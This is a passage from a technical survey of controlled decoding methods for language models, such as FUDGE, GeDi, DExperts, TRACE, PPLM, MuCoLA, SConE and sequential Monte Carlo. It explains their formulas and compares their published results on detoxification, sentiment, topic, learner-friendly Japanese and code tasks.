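Three methods from 2020 and 2021 introduced the main ways of estimating the chance of success. Their experiments steered GPT-2 and other now-obsolete models, so the results are of historical interest, but researchers still use and adapt the formulas.

The most direct of them is described by Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*. They take texts with known outcomes and label every prefix with the outcome of the whole text. A formal sentence of 30 tokens provides 30 training examples, all labelled "formal". A small network $B$ learns to predict the label from the prefix, and the decoder multiplies:

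$$q(v \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(v \mid y_{<t})\; B(y_{<t}, v)$$

If every prefix copies the label of its full sentence, the single word "I" is labelled rude whenever the rest of the sentence is rude. This can still produce the right score. If 30% of sentences that begin with "I" are rude, the score that minimises the cross-entropy loss is 0.3, which is the correct forecast. *Predict, Don't React* objects to copying labels in general, and the objection has more force for longer prefixes. Most of these occur only once in the training data, so the network is trained on one yes-or-no outcome where it needs a probability.

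StreamGuard, the safety guard in *Predict, Don't React*, learns from less noisy targets. For each training prefix, four language models write four continuations each, a guard for complete texts scores all 16, and the average score becomes the target. StreamGuard then predicts this average in a single pass. Its developers use it to stop harmful responses, but its score is the kind of estimate the token-level rule needs.

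The 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses by the end of the first harmful sentence and missed 4.9% entirely. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard of the same size that learns to detect the point where a text has become unsafe, flagged 89.9% by then and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless responses that contained alarming words. Reading token by token still reduces accuracy somewhat. StreamGuard's average F1 on six benchmarks was 81.9, compared with 83.6 for a Qwen3Guard model that reads complete responses.

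FUDGE has to run its predictor separately for every candidate token. To limit the computation, Yang and Klein used small recurrent networks and considered only the model's 200 most probable tokens. They tested the method on three tasks, none of which involves harm.

In the first, GPT-2 had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that rhymed, had ten syllables in the right rhythm and ended a sentence. FUDGE used a separate predictor for each requirement, trained on 10 million samples of GPT-2's own text, and multiplied the three predictions. It succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task. Plain GPT-2 and PPLM, the gradient method from the 2020 toxicity comparison, never succeeded. One of the successful lines rhymes with "fear": "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The model could have written "clear" right after "That's",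 but writing "pretty" first put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

In the second task, the model received a list of words about a topic such as space and had to write on that topic. Yang and Klein also tried the simplest alternative, adding a fixed amount to the logit of every listed word, but the model then often just repeated the list. In paired comparisons, human raters found 75% of FUDGE's texts on topic, against 49% for the simpler method, and rated their fluency at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.5. FUDGE can also favour words that aren't on the list but tend to lead to it. For example, one text about space begins with a "mysterious ship", which soon lands on Earth. FUDGE took 15 minutes to write all 420 texts, while PPLM took a few hours.

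The third task was to make translations from Spanish more formal. The method raised a formality classifier's average score only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the translations stayed as accurate as before. A second model that rewrote the translations in a formal style reached 0.97 but lost much of the meaning, and the standard accuracy score (BLEU) fell from 22 to under 10.

### GeDi: comparing two language models

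Running a classifier once per candidate is wasteful, because a language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens in one pass. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, exploit this by using a language model as the classifier. They train it on labelled texts with a marker for the class at the start, so that it can predict the next token of a toxic comment or of a non-toxic one. If $c$ is the desired class and $\bar{c}$ the undesired one, Bayes' rule gives

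$$P(c \mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{P(c)\prod_{j \le t} p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, c)}{P(c)\prod_{j \le t} p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, c) + P(\bar{c})\prod_{j \le t} p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, \bar{c})}$$

A prefix is probably non-toxic if the non-toxic version of the model assigns it a higher probability than the toxic version does. The program has already computed both versions' probabilities for the earlier tokens, so each step needs only two passes, one for each version, to score the whole vocabulary.

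The comparison also cancels whatever the classes have in common. Krause and colleagues trained a model on positive and negative film reviews and asked it to continue the openings of book chapters. Human raters thought that 61% of the results resembled film reviews when the model wrote positive text by itself, compared with 2% when it only guided GPT-2. Words like "cinematic" are likely in both good and bad reviews, so the comparison doesn't favor them.

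In practice, GeDi departs from Bayes' rule in two ways. It raises each product to the power $\alpha/t$, where $\alpha$ is a learned constant, which keeps the result from depending too heavily on the length of the text. It then strengthens the steering with an exponent $\omega$:

$$q(v \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(v \mid y_{<t})\; P(c \mid y_{<t}, v)^{\omega}$$

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested GeDi in *DEXPERTS* with the recommended exponent of 30. Without an exponent, a token with a class probability of 0.9 gains a factor of 1.125 over one with 0.8. With an exponent of 30, it gains a factor of 34. Part of this increase only compensates for the division by $t$, which makes the influence of any single token small.

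To reduce toxicity, Krause and colleagues trained a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on comments from a public Jigsaw competition, half of them toxic. The training loss combined next-token prediction with a term that rewards correct classification. Using this model to guide a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds, whereas PPLM took 3.1 seconds. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), human raters gave the steered text 1.17 and the unsteered text 1.45, and they rated the steered text slightly better written.

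### DExperts: adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

DExperts, the method of Liu and colleagues, also compares two models but skips the classification. They fine-tune one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert). At each step, they add the difference between the two models' logits to the logits of the model they want to steer:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

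In terms of probabilities, this is

$$q(v) \propto p(v)\left(\frac{p^{+}(v)}{p^{-}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the expert gives a token a probability of 2% and the anti-expert gives it 8%. With $\alpha = 2$, the value used for toxicity, that token becomes 16 times less likely relative to a token on which they agree. The decoder first discards the base model's improbable tokens, so the experts can't bring back a word that makes no sense in context.

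The DExperts formula is similar to the exact token-level rule. If the expert and anti-expert were the base model conditioned on success and on failure, the ratio $p^{+}(v)/p^{-}(v)$ would be proportional to the odds of success after writing $v$. DExperts with $\alpha = 1$ would then multiply each token's probability by the odds of success, where the exact rule uses the probability of success, so it would steer considerably harder than the constraint requires. In the speech example, the odds are 0.25 for "dull", 2.3 for "long" and 9 for "lovely", and the new probabilities would be 9%, 40% and 51%. With $\alpha = 2$, "lovely" would rise to 83%.

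The training data came from another public Jigsaw competition. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it toxic, and as non-toxic if none did. This left about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. On one GPU, the largest pair of models took about 16 hours to train and the smallest about 3.

For the main test, each method generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and Perspective scored them. PPLM ran on only 1,000 prompts because it was so slow. The last column gives the time per continuation of up to 20 tokens.

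| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 25.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.19 |
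| DExperts, medium | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.24 |
| DExperts, large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.33 |

PPLM had almost no effect. This casts doubt on its good result in the comparison by Gehman and colleagues, although that result remained good after correcting for the smaller number of continuations. The restriction to 10 candidate tokens may explain much of the difference, but the two experiments also used different model sizes and settings.

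GeDi reduced toxicity by more than half but more than doubled perplexity. DExperts did better on both measures, and its smallest experts were the most effective, although they had less than a sixth of the parameters of the model they steered. The contrast between the models matters more than the quality of the expert. When Liu and colleagues generated text directly from the non-toxic expert, the toxicity probability was still 0.464.

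The improvement was smaller in human ratings than in Perspective scores. In 240 paired comparisons, raters chose DExperts as the less toxic 10 percentage points more often than they chose GPT-2, and found the two equally fluent. They also favoured DExperts over PPLM, GeDi and further training. A modest difference is to be expected, because the raters compared randomly chosen continuations instead of the worst of 25, and most pairs probably contained two harmless texts.

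DExperts also needs little data and only limited access to the model. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, it reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi. It also worked on a GPT-3 model whose interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens, where the toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. Reversing a strong tendency was harder. On prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, experts trained on film reviews made 36% of the continuations positive, compared with 27% for GeDi and 9% for PPLM.

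### TRACE: an exact forecast from a simpler model

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts all train new networks for each property. TRACE, by Weng and colleagues, instead looks ahead with a much simpler model that stands in for the language model. An example in their paper starts with "It's a pain". The next word could be "in" or "to", and neither is offensive. But "in" often leads to "the ass", while "to" leads to phrases like "deal with". The language model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 and "to" 0.1, and the chance of a non-toxic ending is 0.1 after "in" and 0.8 after "to". Multiplying these gives 0.03 for "in" and 0.08 for "to", so "to" becomes the more likely choice.

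The simpler model is a hidden Markov model. At every step it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, 4,096 in the toxicity experiments. The state determines the probability of each token and of each possible next state. The model's predictions of future tokens depend only on its current state, so a program can calculate the expected future score once per state and reuse it for every text.

This works only if the classifier has a suitable form. Weng and colleagues use their per-token classifier, which multiplies a fixed weight $w(v)$ for each token, and keep every weight between 0 and 1. The program starts at the end of the text, at position $n$, and works backwards. If $E_t(h)$ is the expected product of all weights after position $t$, given hidden state $h$, then

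$$E_t(h) = \sum_{h'} p(h' \mid h)\; E_{t+1}(h') \sum_{v} p(v \mid h')\, w(v), \qquad E_n(h) = 1$$

For a text of 20 tokens, this is a table of about 82,000 numbers. During generation, the program tracks how likely each hidden state is given the text so far, and calculates

$$P(A \mid y_{\le t}) \approx \prod_{i \le t} w(y_i)\; \sum_{h} p(h \mid y_{\le t})\, E_t(h)$$

The result is exact for the hidden Markov model, but only an approximation for the language model.

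The classifier in TRACE is therefore a weighted list of words (strictly, tokens). It ignores word order, and because no weight exceeds 1, adding a word can never raise a text's score. "You don't deserve to suffer" can't get a better score than "You deserve to suffer", so the classifier is bound to fail this minimal pair. Context matters only through the language model itself and through the forecast, which can penalise "in" because of the word that usually follows.

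One of the paper's examples shows this limit. Weng and colleagues built classifiers for 76 characters, using about 300 questions and answers for each, and asked a small Gemma model to define freedom as Thor would. The steered answer uses Thor's vocabulary but isn't written in his voice. It begins "Loki, the son of Odin", and goes on to describe a Norse god in the third person.

For toxicity, they sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Large and trained the hidden Markov model on them. Sampling and training took 20 hours in total on one GPU, and each language model needs this only once. Fitting the weights for a new property then takes about 10 seconds, and steering adds about 20% to generation time. An operator can combine two properties by multiplying their weights. Steering towards political and non-toxic text at once worked about as well as steering towards each separately.

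Weng and colleagues fitted the toxicity weights to Perspective's scores for GPT-2's own outputs, but first sharpened those scores by multiplying the log-odds of non-toxicity by 10 and adding 3. This changes a non-toxicity score of 0.5 to 0.95 and a score of 0.3 to 0.004, so the graded score works almost like a pass/fail rule. They also sharpened the forecast during generation. The next table shows how much the sharpening matters. In the table, DPO is a method that retrains the language model itself on pairs of better and worse texts.

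| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 |
| TRACE without sharpening | 0.353 | 0.196 | 25.44 |
| TRACE, sharpened scores in training | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 |
| TRACE, sharpened in training and generation | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 |

Without sharpening, TRACE made little difference, partly because the score-weighted target is mild. A text with a non-toxicity score of 0.5, for example, keeps half of its original weight. Most of the improvement came from choosing a stricter target.

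TRACE matched or beat DPO on toxicity, and its continuations were more varied, with fewer shared word pairs than DPO's. But the training scores and the evaluation scores both came from Perspective, which favours any method that learned Perspective's scoring patterns. When GPT-4o mini rated Gemma-2B's outputs for non-toxicity instead, TRACE scored 4.69 out of 5, DPO 4.65 and the unsteered model 4.39.

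The paper's results table also includes GeDi, DExperts and PPLM, but Weng and colleagues copied those figures from earlier papers. Unsteered GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 0.520 in the DExperts experiment but 0.254 in the TRACE experiment with the same sampling settings, most likely because Jigsaw had updated Perspective in between. GeDi's copied score of 0.217 therefore looks only slightly better than GPT-2's, although the improvement was originally large. TRACE may well be better than DExperts, but this table can't show by how much.

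### Choosing words that learners understand

The token-level rule works for any property a predictor can forecast. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) used FUDGE to make a chatbot's Japanese simple enough for beginners, who otherwise get replies at a nearly native level.

Their predictor is ModernBERT, a recent and fairly small network. They trained it for 15.5 hours on one GPU to read the beginning of a Japanese sentence and predict which of five difficulty levels the whole sentence belongs to. It then steered Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger open model. At each step, they took the model's 50 most probable tokens and mixed two sets of logits:

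$$\hat{z} = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)\, z$$

Here $z$ comes from the language model, and $a$ is the predictor's logit for the desired level after each candidate token. The formula scales down the language model's logits, so it differs slightly from Bayes' rule, which would leave them at full strength. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the setting in the user study, a token that is 100 times as likely as another under the language model keeps only a 2.5-fold advantage before the predictor's contribution. The restriction to 50 candidates probably keeps this weakening from ruining the text, but fluency still dropped sharply above $\lambda = 0.9$.

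Six students of Japanese, mostly beginners, held a spoken conversation with each of four versions of the chatbot. After every reply, they marked the words they didn't know and said whether they understood the reply as a whole.

| Method | Replies understood | Unknown words | Naturalness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt with examples | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.50 |
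| Easiest of five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.33 |

The third method is a form of best-of-N that ranks replies with a vocabulary list, so if the model writes five difficult replies, the student gets a difficult one. FUDGE can replace a difficult word while the model is still writing. It also stayed effective throughout the conversation, whereas the prompted versions gradually returned to harder language.

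Students understood 30 of FUDGE's 36 replies, compared with 21 of 36 for the next best methods. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six students, and replies to the same student aren't independent. But the students didn't know which version they were using, and their own understanding is a more direct measure than a classifier's score.

Difficulty also suits this kind of control because it depends heavily on vocabulary. The share of unknown words in a reply correlated strongly with whether students failed to understand it (0.78), while an error measure based on a neural difficulty classifier correlated less well (0.40). A word list might therefore be quite effective here too, if the decoder applied it while writing instead of using it to rank finished replies.

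## Steering with classifier gradients and simulated continuations

A prefix scorer has to learn in advance how unfinished texts tend to turn out. Other methods steer with the gradient of an ordinary classifier, or generate several rough continuations and score them.

A gradient gives the change in a verifier's score that would follow from a slight change in the text. The verifier reads each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. If $e$ stands for the embeddings of a whole text and $\delta$ for a small change in them, then

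$$\phi(e + \delta) \approx \phi(e) + \nabla\phi(e)\cdot\delta$$

One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient $\nabla\phi(e)$. The program can then estimate the effect of any small change with simple arithmetic instead of rerunning the verifier.

Text is made of discrete tokens, so a program can't move a sentence slightly in the direction of the gradient. For example, no token lies a tenth of the way from "dull" to "long". The three gradient methods below get around this problem in different ways.

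### PPLM: changing the model's hidden state

PPLM applies the gradient to the language model's internal state, which does change continuously. As a transformer reads a text, it stores vectors called keys and values for every token, and it predicts the next token from them. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, leave the model's weights alone and shift these stored vectors, written $H$ below. At every step, the program does the following:

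1. It runs the model forward and has a classifier estimate the probability that the text will have the desired attribute $a$.
2. It runs backward to find the change in $H$ that would raise this probability fastest, and takes a small step in that direction.
3. After 3 to 10 such steps, it recomputes the next-token distribution and draws a token.

The update in the second step is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

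where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ controls how far the program evens out large and small gradients.

The classifier is a single layer with about 1,000 parameters on top of GPT-2's representations. It looks only one token ahead. A gradient can't pass through a randomly sampled token, so the program gives the classifier an average of the possible next tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities.

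Without a counterweight, the text quickly becomes unrealistic. PPLM therefore adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the modified and original next-token distributions. It also draws the token from a blend of the two:

$$q(v) \propto \tilde{p}(v)^{g}\; p(v)^{1-g}$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the modified distribution, $p$ is the original, and $g$ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. With $g = 0.8$, a token with a probability of 40% in both distributions gets a weight of 0.40. A token with a probability of 40% in the modified distribution but 0.1% in the original gets a weight of 0.12.

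Dathathri and colleagues compared these updates with best-of-N sampling, which used the attribute score to choose among samples. Human raters judged the results, scoring fluency from 1 to 5. A word list defined each topic, and a trained classifier defined sentiment.

| Method | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
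| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient updates, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient updates, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Selection helped much more with sentiment than with topic. Dathathri and colleagues attribute this to the higher base rate of the desired sentiments, but that rate was 19%, not very far above the 11% for topics. The word-list score may also have been a poor way to rank texts by topic. For sentiment, the two techniques worked best together.

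The gradient updates also brought in related words that weren't on the list. In one text steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appear before the first listed word, "laws". Simply raising the probability of the listed words put only 36% of texts on topic.

PPLM's effect on toxicity depended on the prompt. Some prompts began with a trigger, a string that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. With these prompts, PPLM cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6%. With the ordinary prompts "Asians" and "Jews", the share fell from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%, but with "Blacks" it rose from 8% to 10%. The weak effect on ordinary prompts is consistent with the later DExperts experiment, in which PPLM left toxicity almost unchanged and took about 280 times as long as plain GPT-2.

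### MuCoLA: revising a whole passage

PPLM still writes from left to right, so it can't return to an early word that later turns out badly. MuCoLA, by Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, starts with a passage of random tokens and revises every position at once, up to 250 times. The revisions try to lower a quantity called the energy:

$$E(y) = -\ln p(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\big(f(y) - \varepsilon\big)$$

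The first term is low when the language model finds the passage probable. In the second, $f(y)$ is the classifier's probability that the passage is toxic, $\varepsilon$ is the highest value the operator will accept, and $\lambda$ is a multiplier that sets how much the constraint counts. (In practice, the program applies the constraint to logarithms.)

The program adjusts the multiplier after each revision:

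$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(f(y) - \varepsilon)\big)$$

If the threshold is 0.01 and the passage's toxicity is 0.30, $\lambda$ grows until the classifier's gradient outweighs the language model's. Once toxicity is below the threshold, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, and the program goes back to making the passage more probable. The operator therefore sets a limit, such as "toxicity below 0.01", instead of tuning a weight between toxicity and fluency.

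Each revision moves the embeddings $e$ against the gradient of the energy and adds random noise $z$:

$$e \leftarrow \text{Proj}\Big(e - \eta\,\nabla E(e) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta}\; z\Big)$$

This combination of gradient steps and noise is called Langevin dynamics. The noise lets the process escape poor solutions and produce varied texts. The program gradually reduces the noise strength $\beta$. "Proj" replaces each vector with the nearest embedding of a real token, because without this step most low-energy solutions were garbled.

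On the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the DExperts experiment, MuCoLA had a toxicity probability of 0.088 and a perplexity of 29.9, compared with 0.118 and 38.2 for DExperts. Expected maximum toxicity was about the same. However, the DExperts figures exactly match the published ones, so, as with TRACE, an update to Perspective may explain some of MuCoLA's lead. In a small human evaluation, raters found the two methods equal on toxicity and fluency, and MuCoLA more on topic.

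MuCoLA can also enforce several constraints at once, including required words. When GPT-2 XL had to write a sentence containing four or five given words, 99.7% of the outputs contained all of them. But the method failed about 90% of the time when Kumar and colleagues gave it conflicting constraints, asking for positive text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse.

MuCoLA is awkward to deploy. It takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary decoding, and the operator must fix the length of the passage in advance. The classifier must use the language model's own embeddings, which rules out most ready-made classifiers. Passages of 50 tokens often ended in repetition because the method searches for highly probable text. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) describes a later gradient method that works directly with tokens, and reports that it needs less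 computation for decoding and balances fluency and control better.

### SConE: estimating success from a rough draft

SConE (Semantic Control Estimator), Ahmed and colleagues' method, follows the token-level rule from the previous section and uses the gradient only to estimate probabilities. To estimate each candidate token's chance of success, it generates a continuation, then uses the gradient to evaluate many similar continuations without generating them.

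At each step, the program takes the language model's 10 most probable tokens and drafts a continuation of each. In the experiments, the language model wrote a first draft of up to 25 tokens. ModernBERT, which can fill in missing words, then revised the draft using a form of Gibbs sampling, redrawing short blocks of tokens to fit the text around them. To save time, several processes revise the same draft at once, sometimes working from slightly outdated versions of it. The drafts can be crude because the program needs only a rough idea of what might follow each candidate.

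ModernBERT also supplies the alternatives. For every position $i$ in the draft $d$, it gives the probability of each token $v$ given all the other tokens in the draft, written $p(v \mid d_{-i})$. Multiplying these probabilities across positions gives a distribution over whole continuations:

$$\tilde{p}_d(y) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid d_{-i})$$

Texts that resemble the draft get high probabilities. If each of 25 positions had three plausible tokens, the distribution would cover about 850 billion continuations.

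The verifier scores only the draft itself, and a backward pass gives the gradient. The estimated chance of success is then

$$P(A) \approx \phi(d) + \nabla\phi(d)\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p}_d}\big[\bar{e}(y)\big] - \bar{e}(d)\Big)$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\phi(d)$ is the verifier's score for the draft.
- $\nabla\phi(d)$ is the gradient of that score with respect to the text's embedding.
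- $\bar{e}(d)$ is the average embedding of the tokens in the draft.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p}_d}[\bar{e}(y)]$ is the expected embedding, meaning the average of $\bar{e}(y)$ over all the alternative continuations.

The expected embedding is easy to compute because the alternatives at each position don't depend on those chosen at other positions. At each position, the program averages the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. It then averages the results over all positions.

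Suppose the candidate after "Your speech was" is "long", the draft continues "but lovely", and the verifier scores the result 0.70 for politeness. For the last word, ModernBERT gives "lovely" a probability of 0.5, "fun" 0.3 and "pointless" 0.2. According to the gradient, switching to "fun" would change the score by −0.05 and to "pointless" by −0.45. The expected change is $0.3 \times (-0.05) + 0.2 \times (-0.45) = -0.105$. If the other positions made no difference, the estimate for "long" would be 0.595. The program repeats this for all 10 candidates, adjusts their probabilities and draws a token.

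The paper describes the adjustment in two ways. Its equations multiply each token's probability by the estimate $q$, but its pseudocode puts the estimates through a softmax first, which amounts to multiplying by $e^{q}$. A candidate with an estimate of 0.9 gains a factor of 9 over one with 0.1 in the equations, but only 2.2 in the pseudocode. The softmax may be there because a first-order estimate can be negative, and a probability can't.

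### What the first-order estimate loses

The verifier itself can take account of how words combine, but the estimate can't. Written out by position, it is

$$P(A) \approx \phi(d) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_v p(v \mid d_{-i})\;\nabla\phi(d)\cdot\big(e(v) - e(d_i)\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Each replacement has a fixed value, and the program adds these values up. Near the draft, the verifier has become a weighted word list.

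SConE's estimate is still a better word list than the one Weng and colleagues use in TRACE, because SConE derives new weights from each draft. For example, the word "attitude" can count against a draft that is contemptuous of someone but be harmless in a draft about surveys. But the estimate ignores how two changes to the same draft would interact.

Suppose the draft "You don't deserve to suffer" scores 0.8. Replacing "don't" with "really" makes it hostile, which might lower the score by 0.7. Replacing "suffer" with "win" makes it unkind, which might lower the score by 0.4. Making both changes gives "You really deserve to win", a compliment, but the estimate is −0.3 because it subtracts both penalties.

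The distribution over alternatives has the same weakness. Given the draft "She moved to New York", the network might replace "New" with "San" or "York" with "Jersey". Because it picks each replacement independently, the average also includes "San Jersey".

The gradient also becomes less informative when the verifier's score is close to 0 or 1. If the score comes from a logistic function, the gradient is proportional to $\phi(1-\phi)$, which is about 25 times smaller at a score of 0.99 than at 0.5. For a draft that the verifier rates as almost certainly fine, SConE's estimate is therefore close to the score of the draft alone. Ahmed and colleagues don't report a test without the gradient term, so it is unclear how much of the method's success comes from the gradient and how much from looking ahead.

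### SConE's results

The detoxification test used Llama-3.2 1B and 400 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, half of them toxic. For each prompt, each method generated 10 outputs of up to 25 tokens. The same verifier that steered the model also scored the outputs for toxicity, from 0 to 100.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.11 | 37.25% | 12.18 |
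| Best-of-10 | 4.90 | 2.75% | 15.46 |
| SConE | 1.85 | 0.25% | 14.88 |

SConE beat best-of-10 on all three measures, although best-of-10 had already removed most of the toxicity. Without steering, 149 of the 400 prompts led to at least one toxic output, compared with 11 with best-of-10 and one with SConE.

Ahmed and colleagues don't report running times, but SConE probably needs far more computation than best-of-10. A 25-token output takes 25 steps, and each step requires 10 drafts. Even if every draft stops at the 25th token, this comes to about 3,000 drafted tokens, compared with 250 for best-of-10. The experiments also ran two sampling chains for each prefix. With 3,000 tokens, an operator could use best-of-120, which might close much of the gap.

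SConE had a clearer advantage when the desired property was rare. Ahmed and colleagues also steered the model towards toxicity, which is uncommon after a non-toxic prompt. On those prompts, best-of-10 produced at least one toxic output 37% of the time, while SConE did so 88% of the time. Across all prompts, SConE's perplexity rose to 23.87, compared with 13.97 for best-of-10. Some increase is expected, because SConE was forcing the model to generate text it would otherwise rarely generate.

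In the sentiment test, a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews continued the first two to eight words of 600 reviews. SConE raised the average positivity score from 57.1 to 93.1, and the worst of 10 outputs scored 84.5 on average. Perplexity barely changed. The size of its lead over best-of-10 is uncertain, because the paper gives two sets of figures for that method:

| Best-of-10 on sentiment | In the text | In the results table |
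|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts with reliably positive outputs | 70.83% | 95.83% |
| Average score of the worst output | 70.79 | 15.24 |

The figures in the text are more plausible than those in the table. The table's average score for best-of-10 is 60.7. But the unsteered model's outputs average 57.1, and the worst of each 10 averages 12.8, so the other nine must average about 62. The best of 10 can't average less than that unless the slightly different sampling settings made the texts much more negative. The table also lists 95.5% of prompts as giving reliably positive outputs without steering. That is impossible with an average of 57.1 if "reliably" means that nine outputs in 10 score above 80, as defined in the caption. If the figures in the text are right, SConE improved the worst output by about 14 points over best-of-10, not 69.

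In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Ahmed and colleagues say that the outputs satisfy the constraint "with high probability" and omit the earlier figure of more than 95%.

The topic test left little room for improvement. Llama-3.2 1B continued the first 8 to 12 words of 300 web texts on six topics, and the opening words usually settled the topic. The average topic score was 91.9 without steering, 97.5 with best-of-10 and 99.1 with SConE. (The text gives 98.9 for SConE, but the results for the six topics average 99.1.)

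### Sequential Monte Carlo: many drafts at once

SConE discards its drafts after scoring them. Sequential Monte Carlo instead generates many versions of the text in parallel, dropping the unpromising ones along the way and copying the others. Statisticians have long used the technique, and Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied it to large language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They describe the computation it requires as similar to that of beam search.

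Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, combine it with two kinds of check. Cheap rules, such as a grammar, mask forbidden tokens in the usual way. Expensive checks, such as running a piece of code, score only the prefixes that the program has actually written. The algorithm starts with $N$ empty drafts of equal weight and repeats three steps:

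1. Extend each draft by a token, drawn from the model after masking.
2. Update each draft's weight according to the new evidence.
3. If a few drafts hold most of the weight, draw a new set of $N$ drafts from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Heavy drafts get copied, light ones tend to disappear, and all the new drafts start with equal weights.

The update in the second step is

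$$w_t = w_{t-1}\; L(y_{<t})\; \frac{\Phi(y_{\le t})}{\Phi(y_{<t})}$$

$L(y_{<t})$ is the share of the model's probability that the mask left in place, and $\Phi$ is the score from the expensive checks.

The factor $L$ corrects the distortion that masking causes. In the earlier example, about 50 of 100 masked drafts would contain "full of ideas" and 50 would contain "tired". Because the mask removed 90% of the probability of what could follow "full of", the first group has $L = 0.1$ and a total weight of 5, while the second has a total weight of 50. "Full of ideas" therefore gets 9% of the weight, which is the correct share.

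The other factor is the ratio of the draft's score after the new token to its score before it. When the program multiplies these ratios over a whole text, the intermediate scores cancel and only the final score remains. A misjudged prefix therefore wastes computation but doesn't bias the result, provided there are enough drafts. The exception is a score of zero, which eliminates a draft permanently, so a check should give zero only when no continuation can succeed. With a method like FUDGE, by contrast, every error in the prefix score changes the distribution of the finished texts.

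Loula and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, using small and medium-sized Llama models and 10 drafts. In goal inference, the model had to translate the aim of a block-stacking puzzle into a formal language, and the check simulated a plan. In data science, the model wrote Python, and the check ran the unfinished program on a test case. The other two tasks were writing SQL database queries and designing drug-like molecules. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure drug-likeness for the molecules and accuracy for the other tasks.

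| Method | Goal inference | Data science | SQL | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.063 | 0.213 | 0.531 | 0.132 |
| Grammar mask only | 0.086 | – | 0.559 | 0.189 |
| Weights applied only at the end | 0.257 | 0.346 | 0.618 | 0.404 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.419 | 0.407 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

The methods in the last two rows use the same checks and weights and differ only in whether the program drops and copies drafts along the way. Dropping and copying drafts helped considerably on three tasks and made no difference for SQL. It also saved computation. For molecules, five drafts with copying scored 0.552, while 50 without it scored 0.389. In data science, an 8-billion-parameter model with sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.285, higher than the 0.213 of an unsteered 70-billion-parameter model.

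The checks added little time, about 30 milliseconds per token for SQL and less for the other tasks. Many needed to run only at natural breaks, such as the end of a line of Python.

All four tasks have reliable checks that often detect a failure early. For example, a program that crashes on its second line will still crash when finished. Tone and toxicity may be harder to steer, because a classifier's score for an unfinished text is much weaker evidence. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports reducing toxicity, but with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Its nested versions of sequential Monte Carlo consistently beat both best-of-N and a basic form of the method.

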